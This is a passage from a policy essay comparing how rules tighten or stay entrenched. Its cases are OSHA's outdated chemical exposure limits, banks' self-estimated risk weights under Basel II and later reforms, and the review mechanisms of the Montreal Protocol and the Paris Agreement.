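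The opinion illustrated "significant" with two risks. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal. The opinion said the significance test was not a "mathematical straitjacket", but OSHA turned the second example into a working benchmark of one extra death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life.

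A risk that small is very hard to observe directly. Suppose 7 in 1,000 unexposed workers die of a disease, and 8 in 1,000 exposed workers do. To detect the difference reliably (80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level), a study would need to follow about 117,000 workers in each group for their whole careers. OSHA therefore has to extrapolate from people with much heavier exposure, and opponents can challenge every step. Still, OSHA did the analysis for benzene and issued a 1 ppm limit in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

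### The attempt to update everything at once

By 1988 OSHA had issued only 24 standards for individual substances, and it calculated that reviewing the rest one by one would take decades. It therefore decided to update hundreds of limits together, using ACGIH's 1987–88 list to choose which substances to consider. The final rule of January 1989 covered 428 substances. It lowered the limits for 212 and set limits for 164 that OSHA had not previously regulated. OSHA reviewed more than 2,000 studies, surveyed 5,700 firms and estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year.

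Industry and labour mostly supported the update, but some companies and unions sued. The companies argued that OSHA had handled too many substances too quickly to justify the limits. The unions argued that several limits were too weak and that OSHA should have required employers to monitor exposure. Between them they challenged 23 of the 428 limits. In July 1992 a federal appeals court threw out all 428 in *American Federation of Labor v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration*.

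The court accepted that OSHA could deal with many substances in one rule, but held that each limit needed its own supporting evidence. For most substances, OSHA had summarised some studies and announced a limit without estimating the risk or explaining why it had chosen that number. It cited no studies for its limit on aluminium welding fume. For some chemicals, it had set the limit far below the level at which studies found harm, to allow for uncertainty, but had not explained how it chose the margin.

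OSHA's findings on cost were also weak. It had measured dry cleaners' expected costs of controlling perchloroethylene, a solvent, against the profits of the whole "personal services" sector, which includes barbers, funeral homes and photography studios. Dry cleaners said this understated the effect on them more than tenfold. OSHA had not analysed firms that degrease metal parts, the other main users of the solvent.

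Much of this criticism was fair. A funeral home's profits don't show whether a dry cleaner can afford ventilation, and nobody can check a regulator's decision if it cites no studies. The court also pointed out that OSHA had estimated the risks from lead and cotton dust, so its claim that such estimates were impossible for substances that don't cause cancer was hard to accept.

The decision to throw out every limit is harder to defend. The court reasoned that the same faults ran through the whole rule. But in 1991 another appeals court had sent an OSHA rule on shutting off machinery back for a better explanation while leaving it in force. The same approach here would have kept the new limits in place while OSHA repaired its reasoning. Instead the old limits returned, with even less analysis behind them. About 90 percent of the 1989 limits matched ACGIH's recommendations, yet OSHA needed separate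 findings for each substance to adopt them, although it had been free to adopt ACGIH's 1968 list without any findings.

The judges acknowledged that the combined rule might have been the only practical way to make a much-needed revision, and told OSHA to ask Congress for the power to do it. The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court, and in March 1993 OSHA went back to enforcing the old limits. OSHA's *Air Contaminants* (1993) states that many of them were out of date and "not sufficiently protective". This is a clear case of entrenchment, because the regulator itself had published the evidence that the old limits were too weak. One of the 1989 limits, for grain dust, survived because the union federation and the grain industry had settled with OSHA over it.

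### One chemical under three limits

The limits have diverged widely for carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that damages the liver and can cause cancer. In 1989 OSHA lowered its limit from 10 ppm to 2 ppm, and estimated that the new limit would still allow 3.7 extra deaths per 1,000 workers over a working life. The table assumes that risk is proportional to exposure.

| Limit | Eight-hour average | Implied extra deaths per 1,000 workers |
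|---|---|---|
| OSHA, since 1971 | 10 ppm | about 18 |
| ACGIH recommendation | 5 ppm | about 9 |
| California | 2 ppm | 3.7 |

California's limit is the same as the OSHA limit that a court struck down. The risk at all three limits exceeds OSHA's benchmark of one death per 1,000 workers, so even the strictest is not especially cautious. These figures are for a worker who breathes the maximum allowed concentration for a whole career, and most workers breathe less.

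### Smaller attempts and a few successes

OSHA tried again on a smaller scale in 1995. It identified 60 priority substances, cut the list to 20, and chose seven for detailed study. After several years it dropped all seven. For some, exposures had fallen or companies had introduced adequate controls. For others, OSHA decided that a full study of feasibility and cost would take too much staff time.

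GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took an average of seven years and nine months to issue each one, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. The fastest was the 1989 rule that the court threw out. Only 23 of the 58 were health standards. At that rate, OSHA would need more than 270 years to replace the 212 limits it tried to lower in 1989, even if every new health standard replaced one of them.

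Silica and beryllium are the best-known substances for which OSHA has recently tightened the limit. Silica dust, which workers breathe when they cut stone or concrete, scars the lungs and causes cancer. OSHA began work on a new silica standard in 1997 and finished it in 2016. The new limit was 50 micrograms per cubic metre, about half the old limit for most industries and a fifth of the one for construction. OSHA worked on a standard for beryllium, a light metal used in aerospace and electronics, from 2000 to January 2017, and cut the limit to 0.2 micrograms per cubic metre, a tenth of the old one. The main American producer and the steelworkers' union had jointly proposed that figure in 2012, which made it much easier for OSHA to show that the limit was feasible.

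These standards also added requirements that the 1971 limits lack, such as medical checks and exposure monitoring. The heavy burden of proof can therefore produce thorough rules, though it produces very few.

### How much the burden of proof explains

Industry opposition alone doesn't explain why the old limits survived. In 2011, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, supported updating them. At a 1996 meeting, almost everyone from industry and labour agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported OSHA's plan for doing it. Agreement that a baseline is out of date does little to change it if the regulator must win a separate argument over each number.

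Better evidence comes from the occasions when Congress or a court intervened. Nine of the standards GAO studied had deadlines set by law or by a court, and they took an average of 55 months. The other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. For at least three of the nine, Congress also waived some of the usual procedure. For one of these, it told OSHA to revise its rules on needle injuries within six months, and OSHA did. But Congress may intervene when a standard is easy or already well advanced, as the needle rules were, so the comparison probably overstates how much a deadline helps.

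Besides the burden of proof, GAO's interviewees blamed changing political priorities. In the late 1990s OSHA assigned nearly 50 staff from its standards office to a rule on strain injuries, instead of the typical five, and other projects stalled. Congress then overturned the rule. OSHA can issue emergency standards that last six months, but it must prove "grave danger". In 1983 it issued one for asbestos that it expected to prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. A court blocked the standard, partly because it considered that estimate too uncertain.

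Congress could have avoided much of this by letting OSHA repeat the 1971 procedure every few years, so that its limits kept following ACGIH's list. But a private committee would then in effect have been writing federal law without applying the legal tests that OSHA must apply. Some of the committee's limits are meant only to prevent irritation or nuisance. Still, it would have been reasonable to apply less demanding tests when updating limits that had never met the full ones.

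### Whether exposures fell anyway

An outdated limit does less harm if employers stop relying on it. When OSHA dropped its seven priority substances, it found that exposure to carbon disulfide and hydrazine had fallen substantially since 1989. Food manufacturers also acted quickly on diacetyl, a butter flavouring that had severely damaged the lungs of workers at microwave popcorn plants. OSHA had no specific limit for diacetyl, but manufacturers improved ventilation, used less of it or switched ingredients.

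Fear of lawsuits probably helped. Injured workers usually can't sue their own employer, but they can sue the company that supplied the chemical. In one such case, in 2004, a Missouri jury awarded $20 million to a popcorn worker and his wife. State rules also helped. In 1993, twenty-five states and territories ran their own workplace safety programmes, and some kept enforcing the 1989 limits or equivalents. Others had to return to the old limits when the federal government did.

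Multiplying OSHA's estimate of 683 deaths a year by the 33 years since it restored the old limits gives about 22,500 deaths. That is probably much too high, given these changes. But firms had also had 18 years to make voluntary improvements before 1989, and OSHA still estimated then that 4.5 million workers faced exposures above the limits it was introducing. Firms also have less reason to act on a chemical that slightly raises the rate of a common cancer than on one that causes an illness as distinctive as the popcorn workers'. OSHA can inspect only a small fraction of workplaces each year, so it can't tell from its inspections how many workers still depend on the old limits.

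### The deregulatory proposals of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 OSHA proposed changing the respirator requirements in 16 of the detailed standards it has managed to write for particular substances, including asbestos, benzene and lead. It says the changes would remove duplication and let employers use newer equipment. They would not change the 1971 exposure limits. Another proposal would end mandatory medical evaluations for workers who wear N95 masks and some other respirators.

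A federal advisory committee on construction safety opposed the proposed changes for four substances, including vinyl chloride, and supported parts of the proposed changes for nine others, according to AIHA's *14 OSHA Rulemaking Records Reopen After Advisory Committee Recommendations* (2026). The committee also advised OSHA to keep requiring high-efficiency filters for asbestos, lead and three other substances.

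OSHA also wants to remove the expiry date on an exemption that gives employers until November 2036 to fit modern fall protection to all fixed ladders taller than 24 feet. Sidley's *OSHA Schedules Public Hearings on Deregulatory Proposals* (2026) reports that petroleum and chemical industry groups petitioned against the deadline in July 2025, more than eleven years ahead, and that OSHA's proposal would let employers keep existing ladder cages until they replace the ladders.

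Unlike the NRC's backfit rule, OSHA's procedure also slows the loosening of rules. The agency must publish each proposal, take comments and hold hearings on request. It scheduled these hearings to begin in August 2026, more than a year after it published most of the proposals. On 29 October, 27 Democratic members of Congress asked OSHA to withdraw the respirator proposals, which were still pending (Occupational Health & Safety's *Lawmakers Urge OSHA to Reconsider Respiratory Protection Changes* (2026)).

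## Letting banks calculate their own risk: Basel II and its revisions

OSHA has to defend every number in its rules, whereas Basel II, an international agreement from 2004, lets large banks estimate how risky their own loans are. A formula turns those estimates into a safety requirement, so a bank's requirement can fall without any change to the rule.

### Capital requirements and risk weights

A bank's capital is mainly the money its shareholders have invested plus the profits it has kept. It absorbs losses, so a bank with €100 million of loans and €8 million of capital can lose €8 million before its depositors and other creditors are at risk. Capital costs a bank more than borrowed money does, and governments often rescue failing banks, so banks tend to want less of it than is good for everyone else.

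The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, negotiates common standards that its members write into national law. Its first agreement, in 1988, required banks to hold capital of at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. A risk weight is the percentage of a loan that counts towards this total. A €100 million loan to a company had a weight of 100 percent, so it required €8 million of capital. Mortgages had a weight of 50 percent, so €100 million of mortgages required €4 million.

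Every company had the same risk weight, however risky it was, so a bank could replace a safe borrower with a risky one and charge more interest without needing extra capital. Basel II was supposed to fix this. According to the Basel Committee's *The First Pillar*, Basel II kept the 8 percent minimum but let banks use either standard weights, which were still 100 percent for unrated companies, or, with their supervisor's approval, their own internal ratings.

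### The internal ratings formula

The formula estimates how much a loan would lose in a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand years. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (Basel Committee, 2005) gives it in a form equivalent to this:

K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

- K is the capital required, as a share of the loan.
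- PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year.
- LGD, the loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted.
- M is the loan's remaining maturity in years.
- N is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a threshold into a probability, and G is its inverse.
- 0.999 is the confidence level, which corresponds to the one-in-a-thousand year.
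- R measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. For large companies it is about 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD).
- b adjusts for maturity and equals (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)².

The risk weight is K × 12.5, because 12.5 is 1 divided by 8 percent. The formula subtracts PD × LGD, the average yearly loss, because banks are supposed to cover that loss from income and provisions. In the simpler "foundation" version, the bank estimates PD and the regulator fixes the other inputs. In the "advanced" version, the bank also estimates LGD and how much the borrower will owe at default.

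The table shows what happens if a bank halves its estimate of the default probability for a corporate loan with a loss given default (LGD) of 45 percent and a maturity of 2.5 years.

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of such borrowers that default in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year (45% of the line above) | 6.3% | 4.4% |
| After subtracting the average yearly loss | 5.9% | 4.2% |
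| After the maturity adjustment (K) | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |

The results match those in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights*, an annex to Basel II. If a bank has €10 billion of these loans, the lower estimate reduces its required capital from €739 million to €557 million. The €182 million difference would support another €3.3 billion of similar loans.

The saving is proportionally larger for safe borrowers. Halving the estimated default rate from 0.1 to 0.05 percent cuts the risk weight from about 30 to 20 percent, and errors that small are very hard to detect. Among 1,000 borrowers, a supervisor would expect one default a year at the higher rate and one every two years at the lower. Reliably telling the two rates apart would take close to 20 years of records, and longer if defaults cluster in recessions.

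### What German banks reported

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares banks' estimates of default probabilities with actual defaults, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted internal ratings. Supervisors approved their models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new formula and others still under standard weights. The banks reported default probabilities for both groups, but only the estimates for loans under the new formula affected their capital requirements.

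| Loans at the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Average estimated default probability | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate affected the capital requirement | 1.76% | 2.59% |
| Estimate did not affect it | 2.62% | 2.17% |

The banks' estimates were too low where they affected capital and slightly too high where they didn't. The gap in the first row is 0.83 percentage points, within the 0.5 to 1 point range that Behn and colleagues gave in an earlier version of the study. A recession can make honest forecasts look too low, but the same recession did not have that effect on the estimates that didn't affect capital.

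The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrowers, so the researchers also compared loans to the same company in the same year. A default probability describes the company, not the loan, so every bank should arrive at about the same figure. Banks reported default probabilities 22 to 29 percent lower for loans under the new formula.

Banks underreported risk most where they had the most to gain from it. For the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06 percent, but the actual rate was 0.53 percent. Honest errors could explain part of this gap, since the lowest estimates will include many that are low by mistake. But such errors should also make the highest estimates too high, and even those were too low on average. Banks reported lower default probabilities for the same company if they had little capital to spare or depended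 more on lending for their income. Among the 45 banks, larger ones underreported less.

The researchers calculated that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76 percent more for the unsecured part of these loans, if the formula had used actual default rates.

None of this proves fraud, and Behn and colleagues do not allege it. The bias came mainly from loans that banks made after the reform, and banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new formula. One innocent explanation is a winner's curse, in which the bank with the most optimistic view of a company offers it the cheapest loan and gets the business, so the register contains the most optimistic estimate. However, banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk. The interest-rate evidence is weaker, because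 the researchers had to infer the rates from other data and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

Supervisors approved a model only after the bank had used it internally for at least three years, and they required the bank to check it every year afterwards. But they examined hundreds of models one at a time, so they had little data for judging each one, and they did not see the interest rates.

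The rule also gave some banks a reason to defend it. Only large banks could afford to build the models, and those that built them increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to other banks.

### Disagreement between models, and Northern Rock

The Basel Committee tested the models by giving different banks the same portfolio. In a test it published in January 2013, 15 banks calculated the capital needed for one set of trading positions, and their answers ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. In July it published a test in which 32 banks rated the same governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on how the borrowers ranked by risk but disagreed on how risky they were. The choice of model alone could raise or lower a 10 percent capital ratio by up to 2 percentage points, although the effect was within 1 point for 22 of the 32 banks.

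The best-known approval of a bank's models came on 29 June 2007, when the regulator approved those of Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender. In the Basel II annex, a mortgage with a default probability of 0.4 percent and a loss given default of 25 percent has a risk weight of about 17 percent, compared with 50 percent under the old rules. On 25 July Northern Rock announced that it expected surplus capital for the next few years, and raised its interim dividend by 30 percent. In September its customers queued to withdraw their savings. The bank cancelled the dividend, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

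The run happened because Northern Rock relied on short-term borrowing from financial markets, which dried up that August, not because of its models. The capital formula took no account of that risk. The case shows more about model approval, because the bank treated permission to use its models as evidence that it had capital to spare, and the regulator had no quick way to check the data behind the models. In 2010 the regulator fined two former executives over mortgage arrears figures that had left out about 1,900 loans.

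### The case for models

Models are good at ranking borrowers by risk. In the German data, the approved models were slightly better than those still awaiting approval at separating companies that later defaulted from those that didn't. The Basel Committee found in 2013 that up to three quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights came from real differences in what they owned. Defenders of models can fairly say that a safe bank should need less capital than a risky one, and that low risk weights alone are not a sign of cheating.

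They also point out that banks exploit simple rules too, as they did the 1988 weights. American commercial banks had not yet adopted Basel II when the 2008 crisis began, and many got into trouble by buying highly rated mortgage securities, for which the standard rules required little capital. A rule that ignores risk altogether gives a bank that holds only the required capital a reason to replace safe assets with risky ones that pay more.

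Critics reply that a rough measure may work better than a precise one that banks can influence. Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, looked at the capital ratios of about 100 large banks at the end of 2006. The simple ratio of capital to total assets helped predict which banks would fail in the crisis, but the risk-weighted ratio did not. Behn and colleagues doubt that models written by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt their lending to those models too.

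Both sides have good evidence, and their positions are compatible. Banks' models rank borrowers fairly well but understate the overall level of risk when the banks' capital requirements depend on it, so it makes sense to use the ranking and have someone else set a minimum for the total.

### The tightening after 2008

Basel II set a temporary limit of this kind. The requirement for a bank using internal ratings could not fall below 95 percent of the 1988 requirement in the first year, 90 percent in the second and 80 percent in the third. The Committee expected limits based on the old agreement to become impractical over time. In 2009 it kept the 80 percent floor because of the crisis, though countries applied it unevenly.

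The crisis also led to Basel III, which the Committee published in December 2010. The minimum for common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, rose from 2 to 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5 percent. The world's most important banks must also add a surcharge. Large American banks' common equity rose from about 5 percent of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to about 12 percent a decade later, so the tightening happened in practice as well as in the rules.

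Basel III left most of the credit models alone but added a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3 percent of a bank's total exposures, whatever their risk. A bank with €100 billion of loans and an average risk weight of 20 percent needs €1.7 billion of capital under the risk-weighted rules, which is 8.5 percent of €20 billion, including the buffer. The leverage ratio requires €3 billion, and the bank can't reduce that by changing its risk estimates.

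In December 2017 the Committee limited how banks could use their own models. It withdrew the advanced version for loans to large companies and banks, and raised the lowest default probability that a bank may use. It also set an "output floor", which requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion.

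European supervisors also tightened requirements without waiting for new rules. From 2017 the European Central Bank carried out on-site examinations of 200 models at 65 banks. By 2021 its findings had raised the risk-weighted assets under those models by about 12 percent, or €275 billion. A regulator that re-examines models it has already approved can evidently make a self-assessment rule much stricter, but this review took four years and about 100 staff.

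### Delay and partial reversal

The output floor has taken much longer to apply than its authors planned.

| | Output floor starts | Full 72.5% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 agreement | 2022 | 2027 |
| After a pandemic delay in 2020 | 2023 | 2028 |
| European Union | 2025 | 2030 |
| United Kingdom | 2027 | 2030 |

The EU also softened the floor. Until the end of 2032, banks calculating the floor can apply a risk weight of 65 percent instead of 100 to companies without a credit rating, as long as they estimate the company's default probability at 0.5 percent or less. Banks' own estimates therefore help determine the floor that is meant to limit the effect of those estimates. The EU has also postponed its new rules for trading risk twice, to January 2027. Britain chose its 2027 start date in January 2025, saying it wanted to see what the United States would do. Each regulator worries that its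 banks will lose business to countries with weaker rules, so a delay in one country gives others a reason to delay.

The United States already had a stricter floor. Under a 2010 law, its largest banks have had to calculate their capital requirements with both internal models and standard weights and meet the higher requirement. In July 2023 regulators proposed rules that would end the use of internal models for credit risk and, by their estimate, raise capital requirements by about 16 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) gives 9 percent, the figure the Federal Reserve's head of supervision gave in 2024 for a softened version. Banks campaigned hard against the proposal, including with television advertisements during football games, and regulators never finalised it.

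In March 2026, under new leadership, they proposed a replacement. It would also end the use of internal models for credit risk, and on its own it would raise the largest banks' requirements by 1.6 percent. But the Congressional Research Service calculates that, combined with three companion rules, it would cut them by 6 percent. One of these rules reduces the average surcharge on the most important banks from 2.7 to 2.3 percent. Another, final since December 2025, lowers those banks' leverage requirement from 5 percent to 3 percent plus half of a surcharge. The third changes the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which estimate how much each bank would lose in a severe recession. The Federal Reserve approved the final version in September by 6 votes to 1 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will average each bank's results over two years and ask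 for comments on the test's models and scenarios every year. This openness may correct mistakes, but it also helps banks prepare for the test.

The package therefore makes the method stricter but the overall requirement looser. Regional banks would also have to count most unrealised losses on their investments against their capital. Such losses helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. This change alone would raise these banks' requirements by 2.6 percent, but the package as a whole would cut them by 5.6 percent.

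Most of the tightening after 2008 would remain in place. For the most important American banks, the common equity requirement averages at least 9.7 percent, counting the minimum, the smallest allowed buffer and the surcharge. A 6 percent cut would lower it to about 9.1 percent, compared with 2 percent under Basel II. The leverage ratio is a greater concern because it depends less on estimates of risk than the other rules do.

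The main American rules were not yet final on 6 December 2026. The Federal Reserve's board had scheduled a vote for 10 December (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*), and the two other federal bank regulators also aimed to finish by the end of the year. The March proposal set no deadline for putting the new calculations into practice (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*), and it would phase in the largest banks' new requirements over five years.

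## Rules with review dates built in: ozone, climate and air pollution

The Basel Committee tightened its bank rules because of a financial crisis, and no law had set a date for reviewing them. Many environmental rules and some AI laws do have a review clause, which obliges someone to reconsider the rule by a given date. Such a clause makes a weak first version easier to accept, since critics know they will get another chance to change it, but the review may not produce a stricter rule. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, governments first agreed to halve the most damaging chemicals and only five years later agreed to phase them out by 1996. By contrast, the latest round of pledges under the Paris Agreement on climate change has hardly changed how much warming analysts expect.

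### What a review clause can require

Clauses that sound alike can impose very different obligations.

| Design | If officials do nothing | Can they lawfully keep the old rule? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to review | The old rule stays, and someone may sue them | Yes, after a review | US air quality standards |
| Duty to revise | The old rule stays, and someone may sue them | No | The EU's duty to update its car tests if they stop reflecting real driving |
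| Automatic change | The new rule applies | Only if enough of them vote to block the change | The 50 percent cut in the original Montreal Protocol |

Supporters of a stricter rule have to win the argument at every review, whereas if the rule tightens automatically, opponents have to win the argument to stop it. The 1987 ozone treaty scheduled a 50 percent cut for mid-1998, which could have been stopped only by two-thirds of the member governments, together accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption.

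Most review clauses don't favour either direction, so officials can use them to loosen a rule as well as to tighten it. The ozone treaty's members wrote a more pointed one in 1990. They agreed to review their schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it, in the words of UNEP's *Annex I* (1990), which records the decision. (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme.)

### How the Montreal Protocol tightened

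Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. High in the atmosphere, CFCs release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed that developed countries would freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level, then reduce it to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and to 50 percent from mid-1998.

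This soon looked too weak. UNEP's director told governments in London in June 1990 that industrial, scientific and governmental committees had all accepted that halving output would not save the ozone layer (UNEP, *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 1990). Even if production of every ozone-depleting chemical stopped at once, the hole over Antarctica would take 80 years to close.

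The treaty already contained a procedure for acting on such evidence:

1. Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs. The treaty required an assessment in 1990 and at least every four years after that.
2. The parties, meaning the governments that have joined the treaty, meet and decide whether to adjust the limits on chemicals it already covers. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough if they fail.
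3. The adjustment binds every party six months after the UN formally notifies them, including any that voted against it. No parliament has to ratify it. A government that can't accept it has to leave the treaty.

The third step removes most of the veto points that slow other treaties. In 1987 the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of total consumption, which gave the big consumers a lot of power. In London the parties changed the rule so that the two-thirds had to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others (UNEP, *Annex II*, 1990).

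Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The London meeting used both procedures. The adjustment to the CFC schedule took effect for everyone in March 1991. The amendment adding two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, took effect in August 1992, and only for countries that had ratified it. The delay can be much longer for individual countries. The United States took six years to ratify the 2016 amendment that added HFCs, chemicals that had replaced CFCs but warm the climate.

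The table shows how much CFC consumption each version of the schedule allowed in developed countries, as a percentage of the 1986 level. The last row adds up the yearly limits, ignoring small exemptions.

| | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Total allowed from 1991 to 2010, in years of 1986 consumption | 12.8 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

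The London revision loosened the schedule at first by dropping the 20 percent cut due in 1993. It more than made up for this by requiring consumption to end in 2000, whereas the original schedule would have allowed half of the 1986 level indefinitely.

The 1992 review tightened the schedule, as intended. At Copenhagen the parties moved the end date from 2000 to 1996 for both CFCs and carbon tetrachloride, the solvent whose workplace limit OSHA tried to lower in 1989. They had also agreed in London to consider a faster schedule for methyl chloroform, and they brought its end date forward from 2005 to 1996, according to EPA's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*. The procedure still worked in 2007, when the parties sped up the phase-out of HCFCs, another group of substitutes, moving the main end date for developing countries from 2040 to 2030.

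Countries have mostly complied with the tighter rules, and scientists working for the UN expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. In 2018, however, researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the discovery.

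It is harder to say how much of this the review procedure caused. Many developed countries told the London meeting that their national programmes were already well ahead of the treaty, and many wanted to end CFC use by 1997. DuPont, the largest producer, had dropped its opposition to controls. Governments this committed to stricter limits might have found another way to get them. The procedure probably mattered most for speed, because a new treaty for each change would have taken years to ratify. Some countries would also have stayed out.

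### How the Paris Agreement is supposed to tighten

The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Governments knew that their first pledges fell far short of these goals, so the agreement includes a process for strengthening them over time.

Every five years, each country must submit a new pledge, called a nationally determined contribution. Under the progression principle, each pledge is supposed to go beyond the country's previous one and reflect its "highest possible ambition". Two years before each round, the countries assess their collective progress in a global stocktake. The first stocktake ended in December 2023 with a call to move away from fossil fuels in energy systems.

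Countries are legally required to submit a pledge, but each chooses its own target and breaks no international obligation by missing it. The stocktake doesn't grade individual countries, and the committee that oversees compliance can't punish them. No one has the authority to reject a new pledge for failing to go beyond the old one.

A country can also satisfy the progression principle without doing anything new. Suppose a country emits 100 units a year and its existing policies will reduce this to 80 by 2035. It once pledged to reach 95 by 2030, and it now pledges 90 by 2035. The new pledge is stricter than the old one but weaker than what will happen anyway. The climate scientist Rogelj (2026), summarising UNEP's latest report, says that countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than current trends imply.

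Most countries also missed the February 2025 deadline for their 2035 pledges. NewClimate's *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) reports that fewer than a third had submitted one by the end of that September. The executive summary of UNEP's October 2026 report, much of it reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the share at about two-thirds. Countries could also have strengthened their 2030 targets, but Carbon Brief's *UNEP* reports that by September 2025 only 13 countries, which together produced less than 1 percent of global emissions, had updated theirs in the latest round.

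### What the Paris cycle has achieved

Each year UNEP estimates how much the world will warm by 2100. IISD's *New NDCs Narrow Emissions Gap but Gap Remains Large* summarises UNEP's comparison of 2025 with 2015. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) gives the newest UNEP figures, and Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives an estimate by independent analysts.

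| Expected warming by 2100 | UNEP, at the time of Paris | UNEP, 2025 | UNEP, October 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under current policies | just below 4°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| If countries meet their 2030 and 2035 pledges | 3–3.5°C (first pledges) | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |

Projected warming has fallen by about 1°C since 2015, a large change. UNEP warns that its methods changed over the decade, so the exact difference is uncertain. Changes in method and the American withdrawal from the agreement may each explain part of the rise between 2025 and 2026 in its estimate of warming under countries' pledges. Climate Action Tracker estimates that dropping the American targets adds 0.06 to 0.07°C.

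Almost all of the improvement came early. Climate Action Tracker says that collective action has essentially stalled for five years because reversals in some countries have cancelled out progress in others. Its estimate of warming under current policies dipped to 2.6°C but has returned to its 2021–2024 level, and the latest pledges did not change its estimate for the 2030 and 2035 targets. If countries also met their longer-term promises, such as reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century, it would expect 2.1°C of warming. That estimate fell by 0.1°C in the past year, but most of those promises fall due long after the politicians who made them will have left office.

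In its October report, UNEP concluded that countries can no longer hold warming to 1.5°C, even with a small temporary overshoot. On the best remaining path, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then decline. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) compares the cuts this path would require with what countries have pledged, relative to 2025 emissions of 58.4 billion tonnes.

| | Cut needed for the lowest overshoot | Cut if countries meet their pledges |
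|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| By 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

The 45 percent cut means reducing emissions by 5.7 percent a year for ten years, while the pledges amount to 1.2 to 1.6 percent a year. To get back on track at the next round, countries would have to increase their efforts several times over, but the agreement calls for only somewhat more than before.

A weak round also does damage that a later one can't easily undo. Each pledge cycle lasts five years. According to UNEP, emissions at today's level over that period add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. Cuts of 5.0 percent a year starting in 2019 would have kept any overshoot of 1.5°C below 0.1°C. Countries now need to cut faster than that, and the overshoot would still be larger.

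The agreement's defenders can fairly reply that it was never going to work like the ozone treaty, because the United States and China would probably not have accepted binding targets in 2015. A voluntary agreement that nearly every country joined may have been the best available. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. But solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and their falling costs would have encouraged countries to build them without any pledge. Nobody has shown how much of the improvement since 2015 is due to the five-year cycle.

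### Why the ozone ratchet worked better

Five differences between the two treaties could explain the results, and they are hard to separate because they all point the same way.

**Substitutes.** Chemical companies could replace CFCs in most uses within a few years, and the products that used them, such as refrigerators, changed little. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, so replacing them means rebuilding power stations, heating systems, steelworks and vehicle fleets. Cheap solar panels and batteries have recently made part of this much easier.

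**Producers.** A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so a government that wanted to cut production often had to deal with only a few factories. The roughly 60 governments that had joined the ozone treaty by mid-1990 covered more than 90 percent of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. Greenhouse gas emissions are also concentrated in a limited group of countries, with the G20 countries (excluding the African Union) producing 76 percent, but a government that wants to cut its emissions has to change what millions of firms and households do.

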